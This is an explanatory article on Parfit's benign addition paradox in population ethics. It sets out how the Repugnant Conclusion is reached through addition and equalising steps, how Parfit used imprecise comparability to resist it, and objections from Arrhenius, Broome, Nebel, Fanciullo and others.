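# Parfit's benign addition paradox and imprecise comparability

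## What is the benign addition paradox?

The benign addition paradox is an argument in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It begins with a world in which everyone has an excellent life. In the first change, these people become even better off, and many others also exist whose lives are good but not quite as good. In the second, total well-being increases and everyone gets an equal share. Each change looks like an improvement, but together they leave everyone slightly worse off than the people in the original world were. Enough repetitions lead to a vast world of lives barely worth living, and most people who consider that world believe it would be much worse than the original.

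In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Derek Parfit (2016) gave a form of the argument that is especially hard to answer. He responded to it by denying that the second change is an improvement.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The argument ends in what Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit first stated it for populations of at least ten billion. It follows from the utilitarian view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness. If an excellent life rates 100 and a life barely worth living rates 1, ten billion excellent lives have a total of one trillion, and any population of more than a trillion lives at level 1 has a larger total. Parfit compared this to milk, since the largest amount might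 be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

Parfit called the world of excellent lives A and the enormous world Z. Lives in Z contain nothing bad and very little that is good. In a 1986 essay, he described its people as having only muzak and potatoes. By 2016 he thought this description was too simple, because people in such conditions might still compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well. He suggested imagining creatures with much simpler minds instead.

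Giving up utilitarianism does not remove the problem. Someone who refuses to rank worlds by total happiness may still accept what Parfit calls the Simple View, that every life worth living has value in itself and makes the world in one respect better. On this view, a life barely worth living adds a little value, so enough such lives would seem to add more value than any given population of excellent lives contains.

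Parfit considers some ways of weakening the Simple View and finds them worse. Some philosophers say that a person's existence improves the world only if the person's well-being is above a critical level, which is higher than the point at which life becomes worth living. They still have to accept a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives are just above the critical level instead of barely worth living. If lives that are worth living but below the critical level have no value, it makes no difference whether they are nearly good or barely tolerable. If they have negative value, enough nearly good lives would be worse than a smaller number of lives full of suffering. Other philosophers say that each extra good life adds less value as the number of such lives grows, so that their total value never passes some limit. Parfit objects that nobody could believe this of miserable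 lives, since each extra one is just as bad however many there are, and he sees no plausible way to restrict the idea to good lives.

### Mere addition and the Continuum Argument

Parfit's older argument against complacency about Z is the mere addition paradox, which Parfit (1996) traces to a 1982 article of his. Mere addition means adding people whose lives are worth living while leaving everyone else exactly as well off as before. Parfit (1986) states the paradox briefly in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. World A is a population with a high quality of life. World A+ contains the same population and an equally large second group, whose lives are well worth living but less good. The two groups live on opposite sides of the Atlantic, which nobody has yet crossed, so the inequality is not unjust. World B has as many people as A+, all with the same quality of life. That level is lower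 than in A, but high enough that, compared with A+, the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses.

Parfit thought most people would say that B is worse than A. They would also say that A+ is not worse than A, since the extra people have good lives and their existence harms no one, and that B is better than A+, because it has more well-being and more equality. These beliefs contradict each other, because if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A.

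The Continuum Argument reaches Z more directly. Its main premise, which Parfit labels (A), is that for any large group of people with lives equally worth living, the existence of some much larger group would be better, even though everyone in it would have a life slightly less worth living. By this premise, some larger but slightly worse-off world B is better than World A, some still larger and slightly worse-off world C is better than B, and so on down to Z. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third, so Z is better than A.

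Parfit also applies the argument to the line of descent from humans back to the earliest sentient animals. In this case, premise (A) implies that many people living the best possible human lives would be a worse outcome than some huge number of primitive animals with pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun. He takes this as a reason to doubt (A). The Continuum Argument gives no reason to believe (A) except that it seems plausible when applied to a single small step, and someone who finds the end of the sequence incredible can reject (A) for that reason.

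### Where benign addition comes from

Benign addition means adding people whose lives are worth living while making everyone in the original population better off. Several writers put together an argument from benign addition to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit was trying to avoid.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng supplied the equalising step in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), which combined mere addition with a principle he called Non-Antiegalitarianism. This principle says that if two outcomes contain the same individuals, the one with equal utility for everyone and a higher total is better, other things being equal. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *No Theory X in Shining Armour*, reproduces his numbers. A billion people start with a billion units of utility each. A billion trillion people with one unit each are added, and then everyone's utility is set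 to 1.01 units. The total rises at both steps, and at the end everyone's life is barely worth living.

Ng's first step is still a mere addition, and some people are neutral about creating happy people. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) replied that neutrality does not let them avoid the conclusion. If the enlarged world is exactly as good as the original, and the equalised world is better than the enlarged one, then the equalised world is better than the original. He accepted this conclusion as a matter of ideal morality, but allowed existing people to favour their own interests to some extent.

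Torbjörn Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, made the first step benign. He drew the argument from the chapter on mere addition in Parfit's 1984 book, but he says Parfit left out the opening move. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, describes the sequence again. The people in A become better off, and a large number of less happy people join them. Next, the two groups move to a common level, with the worse off gaining more than the better off lose, and another group arrives with lives that are worth living but less good. These steps repeat until the world is close to Z. Tännsjö answers egalitarians who dislike the inequality each arrival brings by arguing that the newcomers have no complaint, since they would otherwise never have existed.

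The word "benign" comes from Michael Huemer. His *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) starts with a million people at welfare level 100. In the second world, the same people are at 101, and 99 million others are at level 1. In the third, all 100 million are at level 3. Total welfare rises from 100 million to 200 million to 300 million. Huemer calls the first step an improvement under his Benign Addition Principle and the second an improvement under Non-anti-egalitarianism, a name he takes from Ng. It follows by transitivity that the third world is better than the first.

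Parfit chose benign over mere addition partly because some people think that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A benign addition makes everyone in the original population better off, while a mere addition benefits none of them. The new people, if one counts their interests at all, would also be glad of the change. Everyone who exists in either world would therefore have self-interested reasons to prefer the world with the addition, and it is hard to see on whose behalf one could object. Parfit's other reason was that he thought A+ might fail to be worse than A without being at least as good as A, which left a gap in the older argument.

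Huemer and Tännsjö also question the intuition against Z. People may be asking which world they would like to live in, which ignores how many others get to live at all, and nobody can picture a billion lives as distinct from a million. Tännsjö suggests that many ordinary lives may be only just worth living, in which case Z is less dismal than it sounds. Parfit was not persuaded by the point about large numbers, because one can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough without picturing the number. Tännsjö concedes that when the intuition against Z fades, no intuition in favour of Z replaces it, so the case for accepting the conclusion rests mostly on the argument's premises.

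### The Up Down Argument

Two arguments in Parfit's 2016 paper have this structure, though he never uses the word "benign" there. He calls one of them the Up Down Argument. World A contains N people at level 100. World Alpha contains N people at level 200 and a million times as many others at level 1. World Y contains as many people as Alpha, all at level 2.

Alpha seems better than A, because N people have far better lives than anyone in A and all the others have lives worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because the same number of people have about twice the total well-being (2,000,002N compared with 1,000,200N) and share it equally. So Y is better than A, although everyone in Y is at level 2. Someone who could create these worlds would get from A to Y by making the existing people better off, adding people whose lives are worth living, and then redistributing well-being. Parfit thought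 this argument harder to answer than the Continuum Argument because its premises do not require that extra people make the world better in any way. The gain to the N best-off people can be enough to make Alpha better than A.

The argument's weak point is the move from Alpha to Y, where the quality of the best lives falls from 200 to 2 and everything that made them excellent disappears at once.

### The third argument

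Parfit's other argument, which he introduces only as a third one, spreads that fall over many small steps. World A again has N people at 100. Raised A Plus has N people at 101 and a million times as many others at 95. World B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at 99. Parfit warns that numbers make such comparisons look more exact than they are, but the numbers show what changes at each step.

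| World | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N at 100 | 100N | 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N at 101; 1,000,000N at 95 | 95,000,101N | about 95 |
| B | 1,000,001N at 99 | 99,000,099N | 99 |

Premise (H), for the addition step, is that Raised A Plus is better than A, since N of its people have a higher quality of life than anyone in A and the quality of life of the rest is not much lower. Premise (I), for the equalising step, is that B is better than Raised A Plus, since the same number of people have a greater and more equally distributed sum of well-being. By transitivity, B is better than A.

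The addition step lowers the average, so a person who ranks worlds by average well-being would reject (H). Ng thought that this discredits the average view. In an email that Overcoming Bias quotes, he imagines 100 million people at 100 who rise to 110 when another 100 million appear at 80. The average falls to 95, so the average view counts the change as bad, although everyone who exists is happier for it. Critical-level views don't help either, because people at 95 are above any critical level that a defender would be likely to set.

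In the equalising step, the N best-off people lose two levels each, and a million times as many people gain four levels each. The losses total 2N levels and the gains total 4,000,000N.

This reasoning does not depend on starting at level 100. If we start from B, raise everyone to 100, add a million times as many people at 94, and equalise at 98, the new world is better than B. Each round lowers the common level by one and multiplies the population by 1,000,001. After 99 rounds everyone is at level 1, and there are about 10^594 times N people. (In the last four rounds the newcomers must be less than six levels below the others, or their lives would not be worth living. From level 2, for example, we can raise everyone to 3, add people at 0.5 and equalise at 1.) No universe like ours could hold so many people, but Parfit had argued in 1984 that such a merely technical impossibility does not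 stop a case from testing a moral principle.

This version blocks two earlier replies. One could object to mere addition that the extra people bring no benefit to anybody already there, but in the addition step here everybody already there gains, and Parfit thought that (H) could not be defensibly denied. One could answer the Continuum Argument by rejecting premise (A), which was supported only by its own plausibility. Now (H) and (I) together imply that B is better than A, which is an instance of premise (A), and the same reasoning at lower levels yields the rest of the sequence. Anyone who still believes that Z is worse than A must reject (H) or (I), each of which is more plausible than premise (A).

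## How does Parfit use imprecise comparability to escape?

Parfit rejects (I). He thinks that when two things differ greatly in kind, neither may be better than the other even though they are not exactly equally good. He calls this relation imprecise and explains it with examples from outside population ethics.

### Imprecise equality

Some comparisons of value are fairly precise. If two pains are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, the longer one may be twice as bad. But if one pain is longer and the other more intense, Parfit thinks that no scale settles how much extra length makes up for a given difference in intensity, so there is no exact truth about how much worse one of them is. He takes the same view of choices between careers, and of some comparisons that don't involve value, such as which of two rooms is more untidy. He thinks this imprecision would remain even if we knew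 all the facts and used no vague words.

Parfit called imprecise comparability "rough comparability" in 1984. Ruth Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes his example of Proust and Keats, who could not have been exactly equally great writers. In 2016 he used Einstein and Bach, a kind of case he credits to Chang. Genius can be compared across the two fields, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists and Einstein a greater one than many bad composers, even though it may seem senseless to ask which of the two men was greater. Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, explains why they were not exactly equal. If they had been, a slightly greater Bach, who finished *The Art of the Fugue*, would have been a greater genius than Einstein, and that does not seem to follow.

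Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than only one of them. Suppose that being a fairly successful writer would be no worse for you than being a doctor, and that being a doctor would be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Being the less successful writer would still be worse than being the more successful one. So "not worse than" is not transitive, and neither is "not better than". "Better than" remains transitive, because the only career in the example that is better than another is the more successful writer's.

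It also follows that "not worse than" does not mean "at least as good as". Something can be better in one way, and not worse in any other, without being better overall.

### Imprecision and mere addition

Parfit had suggested this kind of answer to the mere addition paradox in 1984. If A+ is only imprecisely as good as A, then B can be better than A+ without being better than A. The doctor's career corresponds to A, the less successful writer's career to A+, and the more successful writer's career to B.

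If we accept this answer, we have to give up the belief that B is worse than A. If A were better than B, and B were better than A+, then A would be better than A+, which contradicts the claim that A and A+ are imprecisely equal. We can say only that B is not better than A.

In *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* (2007), Mozaffar Qizilbash formalized Parfit's suggestion, using Chang's term "parity" for the relation between A and A+. On his account, "at least as good as" is still transitive, but in some pairs of worlds, neither is at least as good as the other. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, he describes parity views as setting a neutral range of well-being. On these views, if we add people within that range and leave everyone else unaffected, the new world is on a par with the old one.

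Nebel discusses a version called critical-band utilitarianism, which makes the idea easy to calculate. Each life counts for its well-being minus a critical level, and there is a band of critical levels instead of one. A world is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every critical level in the band. Suppose the band runs from 0 to 5 and A contains ten billion people at level 100. A+ adds a trillion people at level 1, and Z contains as many people as A+, all at level 2. The totals, in billions, are as follows.

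| Critical level | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| 5 | 950 | −3,050 | −3,030 |

A+ has a higher total than A at critical level 0 and a lower total at critical level 5, so the two are on a par. Z has a higher total than A+ at every level in the band, because it has the same number of people and more well-being. But Z and A are also on a par, so the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion fails. Nebel points out that a weaker conclusion still follows, namely that however many excellent lives a world contains, a large enough world of mediocre lives would be no worse.

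Benign addition blocks this escape. Raised A Plus is better than A at every critical level in the band, because the original people gain and the newcomers, at 95, are far above the band. B is also better than Raised A Plus at every such level, so B is better than A.

The band makes a difference only in much later rounds. If a world at level 8 rises to 9 and a million times as many people appear at level 3, the total goes up at critical level 0 and down at critical level 5. To stop the sequence there, we would have to deny that a benign addition makes the world better. But Parfit's reason for accepting (H) applies just as well in the later rounds. If we accept that reason, we have to look for the imprecision in the equalising step.

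### The Linear Model and the Imprecise Lexical View

Parfit thinks people resist imprecision because they picture value as a position on a line, which he calls the Linear Model. On this model, if one thing starts out better than another and gets steadily worse until it is the worse of the two, they must be exactly equal at some moment. Parfit thinks there need be no such moment when the things are very different. He also gives up measuring the value of such things with real numbers, because numbers are as precise as points on a line.

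This matters because the Imprecise Lexical View, which Parfit wants to defend, makes no sense on the Linear Model. On this view, every life worth living has value that does not diminish as the number of such lives grows. Yet excellent lives are lexically better than much poorer ones, so a world of many excellent lives is better than a world with any number of the poorer ones. If each poor life added the same positive number to a world's value, enough poor lives would add up to more than any number we gave to the excellent lives. Parfit concludes that such numbers cannot represent these values, and he does not think this refutes the view.

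James Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that some conflict remains even without the numbers. If no quantity of poor lives can be better than a certain number of excellent ones, then the value of the poor lives has an upper limit in one sense. Fanciullo thinks defenders of the view should stop saying there is no limit.

Parfit could give up a single numerical scale without appealing to imprecision since, as Nebel notes, one kind of good can be lexically better than another even if every pair of outcomes has a definite ranking. He needs imprecision to answer a different objection. Lives form a continuum, so if excellent lives are lexically better than poor ones, there would seem to be some point where lives just above it are lexically better than lives just below it, although the two are almost the same.

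Parfit replies that there are zones of imprecise equality instead of a point. He imagines people who stop developing at different ages. The best adult lives are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 12, which are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to the age of 1. If "not better than" were transitive, the best adult lives would not be lexically better than the lives of people who remain babies. Since it isn't transitive, Parfit can say that the best adult lives are lexically better than those lives. Fanciullo reads the zones as overlapping, so that each kind of life shares a zone with its neighbours, but lives far enough apart do not share one.

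Parfit makes the same claim about a single life. A life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops, no matter how long it lasted, would be worse for someone than one of the best adult lives.

### Denying the Continuum Argument

The Continuum Argument assumes in premise (A) that enough extra people can make up for any slight loss in quality of life. Parfit replaces (A) with claim (D), that the larger world in each step would at most be imprecisely as good as the smaller one. He says that neither the slight loss nor the gain in numbers outweighs the other, so each world may be no worse than the one before it, while Z is worse than A. He doesn't say that the loss outweighs the gain, because it would be hard to believe that a larger population is always worse if everyone in it is slightly less well off.

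Parfit holds that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion, and he finds (D) less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He is also suspicious of arguments that proceed by one small step at a time. For example, many acts that help to overheat the atmosphere seem harmless when considered alone.

Still, (D) is a strong claim. It implies that no number of people at level 99 would be better than N people at level 100, even though lives at 99 are also excellent. To block the argument, Parfit needs only some of the steps to fail.

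John Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that we do not have to deny (A), because the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow from it. Broome considers only worlds in which everyone is equally well off. Under premise (A), which he calls Substitution, for each such world there is a better one with more people at some lower level, but the premise does not specify how much lower. The levels could run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, with each step covering half the remaining distance to 50. Every world in this sequence could be better than the last, but the sequence would never reach 50, let alone the level of a life barely worth living. The Continuum Fallacy is to assume that an endless series of reductions must eventually reach any lower level we choose.

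Broome therefore sees no paradox that imprecision could solve. Even if all these worlds can be ranked exactly, it might be that no world at or below a certain level is better than A, however many people it contains. He adds that this does not commit us to saying each extra life has less value than the last.

The argument would be valid with a stronger premise, which Broome calls Sequential Substitution. It states that some finite series of improvements leads from A to a world of lives barely worth living. Because "better than" is transitive, he regards this premise as equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks people find it attractive because they confuse two similar claims. The first is that for every world there is some reduction in well-being that enough extra people would make up for. The second is that there is some fixed reduction that enough extra people would make up for in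 every world. If only the first claim is true, the sequence can converge, and he doubts that our intuitions can tell the two claims apart.

Broome sets aside other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, and his objection does not defeat the third argument. Parfit uses (A) to extend that argument from B down to Z, so his wording has the gap that Broome describes. But we can fill the gap by applying (H) and (I) directly in each round. Each round lowers the common level by the same amount, so the levels cannot converge on one above 1.

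If, as Broome allows, no world at or below level 50 is better than A, then at least one addition or equalising step on the way down is not an improvement, and we still have to say which. (H) rests on the better lives of the original number of people, and (I) on a larger and more equal sum of well-being. Neither rests on the intuition Broome distrusts, that extra people can make up for a loss of quality. But Broome does show that a step can fail to be an improvement without any imprecision, since in an exact ranking the more equal world could be worse or exactly as good.

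### Why Y is worse than Alpha

Parfit answers the Up Down Argument without using imprecise equality. He accepts that Alpha is better than A, but claims that Y is worse than Alpha, even though Y has more total well-being, distributed more equally. Everyone in Y lives at level 2, with no art or science and no deep loves or friendships. Nobody achieves anything, even by bringing up children well, and nobody is morally good. In one version of the case, the people in Y are like two-year-olds who never develop. Parfit thinks this loss of quality makes Y the worse world.

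He then separates the question of which world is better from the question of which we ought to choose. One possible view is that we ought to choose Alpha over Y because Alpha is better. Another is that we ought to choose Y, although it is worse, because the same number of people would have more well-being and share it more equally. Parfit doesn't decide between these views. Both imply that Y is worse than A and that it would be wrong to choose Y over A.

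The second view has an odd result. Parfit says that when all three worlds are available, we ought to choose A, although Alpha is better. So a person who would choose Y over Alpha ought to choose A once it becomes available. This conflicts with act consequentialism, the view that we ought always to do what makes things go best. Parfit suggests that if act consequentialists gave up their view, they might find it easier to believe that Y is worse than Alpha, since they could still say that we ought to choose Y.

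### From numbers to conflicting values

The third argument needs a different answer, because its equalising step involves no such collapse in quality. Parfit's first account of imprecision could not have provided one. He spoke on the subject in July 2014, from notes entitled *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion*, and again in a lecture for the Rolf Schock Prize, which he won that year. In the lecture, as Gustaf Arrhenius quotes it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Parfit said that a difference in the number of people is enough to make two worlds less precisely comparable.

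Nebel objects that this proves too much. A world with two people at level −1 is clearly worse than a world with only one person at that level. But if each extra life added some imprecision, a slightly bad life should not be enough to make the world worse. If a slightly bad life is enough, it is hard to see why a slightly good life would not be enough to make the world better.

Number-based imprecision also does not affect (I), since Raised A Plus and B contain the same number of people. It could affect only the addition step, which Parfit accepts as an improvement. Arrhenius urged him to appeal instead to conflicts between values, which can arise whether or not the populations differ in size.

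*Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (Arrhenius 2016) examined the version in the lecture, which Parfit no longer held by the time the paper was published. Arrhenius recalls that Parfit changed his own paper at the last minute and that the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Theoria*. Parfit later wrote to Arrhenius that this criticism had made him change it. Nebel reports that his own arguments also played a part.

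### Claim (K)

Parfit accepts (H) and replaces (I) with (K), the claim that B and Raised A Plus are imprecisely equally good. B is better in that its people have more well-being in total and share it equally. But the best things in people's lives are worse in B, because the best lives fall from 101 to 99. Parfit claims that this conflict between values makes the two worlds only imprecisely comparable.

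If (H) and (K) are both true, B cannot be worse than A. If it were, Raised A Plus would be better than A and A would be better than B, so Raised A Plus would be better than B, which contradicts (K). According to (D), B is also not better than A, so the two must be imprecisely equally good. The same reasoning applies to each later round. But because imprecise equality is not transitive, a world many rounds later can be worse than A even though no single step makes things worse.

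The printed paper has some slips in this passage. On page 126 Parfit swaps the labels (H) and (I), giving (H) as the claim that B is better than Raised A Plus and (I) as the claim that Raised A Plus is better than A. A little later he writes that (I) is not in itself plausible, but he means (K). On page 125 he attributes the claim that Z is the best of these worlds to (E), which is a premise of the Up Down Argument, and a footnote there refers to claims (P), (Q) and (R), which he never states.

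Parfit admits that (K) is implausible on its own. It is hard to believe that so slight a loss to the best-off people could keep B from being better when so many others gain more. He defends (K) with the same test he applied to the Continuum Argument. If we reject (K) and accept (I), we must believe that some vast number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent lives, and Parfit finds that much harder to believe.

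## Is it credible that the more equal world is not better?

Parfit's case for (K) depends on a conflict between the quality of the best lives and B's advantages in total well-being and equality. If these values don't conflict, (K) has no support apart from the wish to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Do the values conflict?

Arrhenius doubts that they do. The majority might rise from 95 to 99 because the best things in their lives improve, for example through deeper friendships. Quality would then fall slightly for N people and rise by more for a million times as many, so it is unclear what would count against B.

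Parfit could reply that what matters is how good the very best lives are. He says that people who care about the quality of life needn't be elitists, who care most about the well-being of the best off, because someone with a short life might enjoy better things than anyone else and still have less well-being than they do. But he also asks us to suppose that in his examples the people with lives of higher quality have more well-being, so this distinction does not help him here. Giving special weight to the quality of the lives at 101 means giving special weight to the best off.

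Arrhenius also describes a version of the two worlds in which everyone has the same good things, including friendships, art and achievements, and the people at 95 are worse off only because they suffer more. In B, everyone suffers equally. With Parfit's numbers, B would also contain less suffering overall, since total well-being is higher by 3,999,998N. The only loss is that N people suffer a little more.

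One might answer that this could happen in the first round but not in every round, because the good things must get worse at some point if lives are to become barely worth living. Arrhenius disagrees, because a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering may be barely worth living as a whole, although it contains the best things in life.

Nikhil Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, gives an example in which the bad things increase gradually. The people in a population have excellent lives. They all have a painful chronic illness, but painkillers in the water supply remove all the pain. As someone slowly lowers the dose, people keep the same art and relationships but enjoy them less, until their lives are barely worth living.

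### One person at a time

The example with equal good things changes what the two worlds contain. Another of Arrhenius's arguments applies even if the best lives do lose something. He calls the general form of Parfit's third argument the Sequential Dominance Addition Paradox. Its addition steps rely on Dominance Addition, his name for the principle that a benign addition is an improvement. Its equalising steps rely on Inequality Aversion, the principle that for any group of best-off people there is some number of worst-off people such that it would be better if everyone were at a given level in between.

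This condition is weak despite its name. A theory can satisfy it and still hold that a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person's fall from 20 to 10. The condition mainly rules out theories that give absolute priority to the best off, such as one that ranks worlds only by the welfare of their best-off people.

Still, Inequality Aversion allows small gains for many people to outweigh enormous losses for a few, which is open to doubt. Teruji Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, asks whether barely noticeable benefits to enough people could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. If not, Inequality Aversion is false. Thomas also suggests that the number of high-quality lives may matter in addition to total well-being and equality, which is close to Parfit's reason for preferring Alpha to Y.

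But the third argument does not need Inequality Aversion. Arrhenius derives its equalising steps from a weaker condition, Non-Elitism, which Thomas agrees sounds compelling. Under Non-Elitism, a slight loss to one of the best off can be outweighed by gains at least as large to enough of the worst off, leaving the loser and the gainers at the same level. This must hold whatever other people's levels are, as long as they fall in the range from the worst off to the best off.

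We can apply this to Parfit's numbers by dividing the equalising step into N exchanges. In each exchange, one person falls from 101 to 99 and a million people rise from 95 to 99.

| World | People at 101 | People at 99 | People at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised A Plus | N | 0 | 1,000,000N |
| After one exchange | N − 1 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000(N − 1) |
| After N exchanges (B) | 0 | 1,000,001N | 0 |

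In each exchange, one person loses two levels and the others together gain four million. If every exchange is an improvement, B is better than Raised A Plus by transitivity. So if (K) is true, at least one exchange is not an improvement.

It is hard to say which one. If what matters is the level of the best lives, that level stays at 101 until the last exchange, so one remaining life at 101 would have to make all the difference. If what matters is how many people have lives of the highest quality, each exchange removes one such life, and Parfit would have to say that this loss can offset a million larger gains.

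Non-Elitism implies only that some number of gainers is enough, so Parfit could say that more than a million are needed. But this would not stop the argument. We could add a billion or a trillion people at 95 for each original person, and (H) would be just as plausible, since the original people would still gain and the others would still have excellent lives. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit has to hold that, in at least one round, no number of gainers would be enough.

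Arrhenius objects that this makes the imprecision "greedy", Broome's word for incomparability that spreads far beyond its intuitive limits. Perhaps there is no exact answer when one person's slight loss is set against another's slightly larger gain. But as more people gain, the exchange should at some point become a clear improvement.

Someone who accepts Parfit's answer to the Continuum Argument already believes that extra people cannot always make up for a loss of quality. But those extra people would never exist in the smaller world, so they lose nothing if it comes about. In the exchanges, by contrast, the million people exist either way, and each is worse off if the exchange does not take place.

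Parfit might do better to give up (K) for the first round and apply the same idea to a later one, where something important disappears. Venkatesh quotes a similar proposal by James Griffin, who suggested stopping the slide where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty or form deep relationships. It is easier to believe that no number of gains could outweigh such a loss. But if people lose this capacity gradually, we can divide the change into small steps and repeat the argument for each.

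Thomas avoids this problem by denying that a series of small steps always leads from excellent lives to poor ones. In his main example, a theory ranks worlds by their total love and uses money only to break ties. Love and money both come in whole units, and losing a unit of love is never a slight loss, however much money goes with it. This theory satisfies Non-Elitism and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. To adopt it, Parfit would have to give up his view that lives form a continuum. Arrhenius finds it hard to deny that small steps are possible, because we can always make a life slightly worse by shortening it by a minute or adding a minor pain.

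### Three versions of World Z

The lives in World Z could be barely worth living for different reasons, and Parfit distinguishes three versions. Drab Z is the world of muzak and potatoes. In Roller-Coaster Z, people live as long as those in A and have equally good things in their lives, but also much that is very bad. In Short-Lived Z, people live only as long as some flowers bloom. Parfit finds Short-Lived Z significantly less repugnant because it would still contain some of the best things in life. He sets aside the questions that Roller-Coaster Z raises and assumes that Z takes the drab form.

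Suppose in every round of the third argument the newcomers have all the good things the original people have, and are worse off only because they suffer more. Each equalising step then spreads the suffering evenly and reduces its total. After enough rounds we reach Roller-Coaster Z. The good things have not become worse at any step, so Parfit's reason for (K) does not apply to any of the steps.

Parfit's main reason for accepting (H) still applies to the later addition steps, even if they bring in a great deal of suffering, because the newcomers' lives are worth living and everyone already there gains.

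Parfit might accept that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A but still reject the Repugnant Conclusion for Drab Z. Arrhenius replies with a condition he calls Egalitarian Dominance. If two worlds have the same number of people, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first world is better, other things being equal. So if everyone in Roller-Coaster Z is at level 1, a Drab Z of the same size with everyone at level 2 is better than Roller-Coaster Z and, by transitivity, better than A.

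One could escape by denying that drab lives can ever be better than roller-coaster lives that are worth living. But Arrhenius asks us to imagine roller-coaster lives in which the suffering slightly outweighs the good things. These are worse than drab lives that are worth living. If we add a few happy days, making the roller-coaster lives just worth living, they could surely still be worse than some drab lives.

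The condition is easier to resist if we question the clause "other things being equal". On Arrhenius's own reading of Parfit, the quality of the good things in people's lives adds to the value of a world beyond what it adds to their well-being. If so, other things are not equal, because Roller-Coaster Z contains great art and deep love and Drab Z contains neither. But then Parfit would have to say that Drab Z might not be better even though everyone in it is better off, which is a lot to accept in order to avoid the conclusion.

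Venkatesh distinguishes between a world of drab lives and a world of roller-coaster lives. He thinks people who care especially about the best things in life have a reason to deny that enough drab lives would be better than any number of excellent ones. In his view, this reason does not apply to roller-coaster lives, and a huge population living such lives might even produce greater art and a wider range of relationships than a small population would.

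Although Venkatesh is discussing the Up Down Argument, his point also bears on the equalising step. He argues that Parfit's concern for the best things in life is incompatible with Non-anti-egalitarianism, the principle Huemer used for that step. He therefore considers a weaker principle, which applies only when the more equal world also has at least as many of the best things in life, and they are at least as good. This principle does not imply that a world of drab lives would be better than A, but it still leads to the conclusion that a world of roller-coaster lives would be. Because those lives are barely worth living, this is still the Repugnant Conclusion, though Venkatesh thinks it is easier to accept than the version about drab lives.

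Anyone who takes this position has to reject Egalitarian Dominance or deny that it applies. Otherwise, they would have to accept that a drab world is even better than the roller-coaster world, which is better than A.

### Lives of one minute

Fanciullo argues that the Imprecise Lexical View also fails to avoid a conclusion about Short-Lived Z. He shortens its lives to one minute of ecstasy, since Parfit thought that even a life of one ecstatic hour would be too good to count as barely worth living. To keep the quality the same as in A, he imagines that each person has one minute of an A-life, with that life's memories.

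We can get from A to Short-Lived Z through a series of populations, each larger than the one before and with slightly shorter lives. Only the number of people and the length of their lives change, and both can be measured exactly, like the lengths of the equally intense pains in Parfit's example. Fanciullo concludes that there is no imprecision in the series either, so each population is better than the one before if it contains more life of the same quality. Short-Lived Z is therefore better than A.

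He considers the reply that imprecision might come from a conflict between the total and the average. As the lives become shorter and more numerous, the total rises and the average falls. He answers with an example in which one person suffers pain for ten seconds and then for another twenty. He thinks it would be exactly as bad, setting aside fairness and desert, if three people each suffered the same pain for ten seconds. If two people suffered it for ten and fifteen seconds, the total would fall from 30 seconds to 25, which would be better by a factor of 1.2.

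This reply depends on treating people as containers for experiences, and Parfit has a reason to reject that. His list of the best things in life includes deep love, achievement and bringing up children well, all of which take time. Someone who exists for a minute has not raised a child, even if they seem to remember doing so. If these things have value beyond how they feel, one-minute lives do not have the same quality as lives in A. Some of the best things disappear as lives get shorter, and imprecision could arise as they do. A defender who thinks that only experiences matter cannot give this answer.

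Fanciullo next adds a hundred drab years to each life and spreads the minute of ecstasy across them, at about 0.6 seconds a year. Everyone has more well-being than in Short-Lived Z and the same amount of ecstasy, so he takes the new world to be better. It follows that the new world is also better than A. He calls this the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion, because the lives in the new world are hardly different from those in Drab Z.

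A defender of Parfit might accept this, since the extra years only improve lives that the view already counts as good enough. Fanciullo doubts that anyone who finds Drab Z repugnant would feel much better about it if each life gained one minute of ecstasy. If this small difference doesn't matter, and the new conclusion is acceptable, then so is the original, and Parfit's view is not needed to avoid it. Fanciullo notes that in 2004 Parfit called a similar conclusion hard to believe, but less repugnant than the original.

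One could also argue that the longer lives are not better, because their average quality is so low. Fanciullo objects that everyone would prefer to go on living, and that judging a life by its average quality has terrible implications. On that view, adding a little torture to someone's minute of ecstasy could be better than adding many years of mild enjoyment, if the torture lowered the average less.

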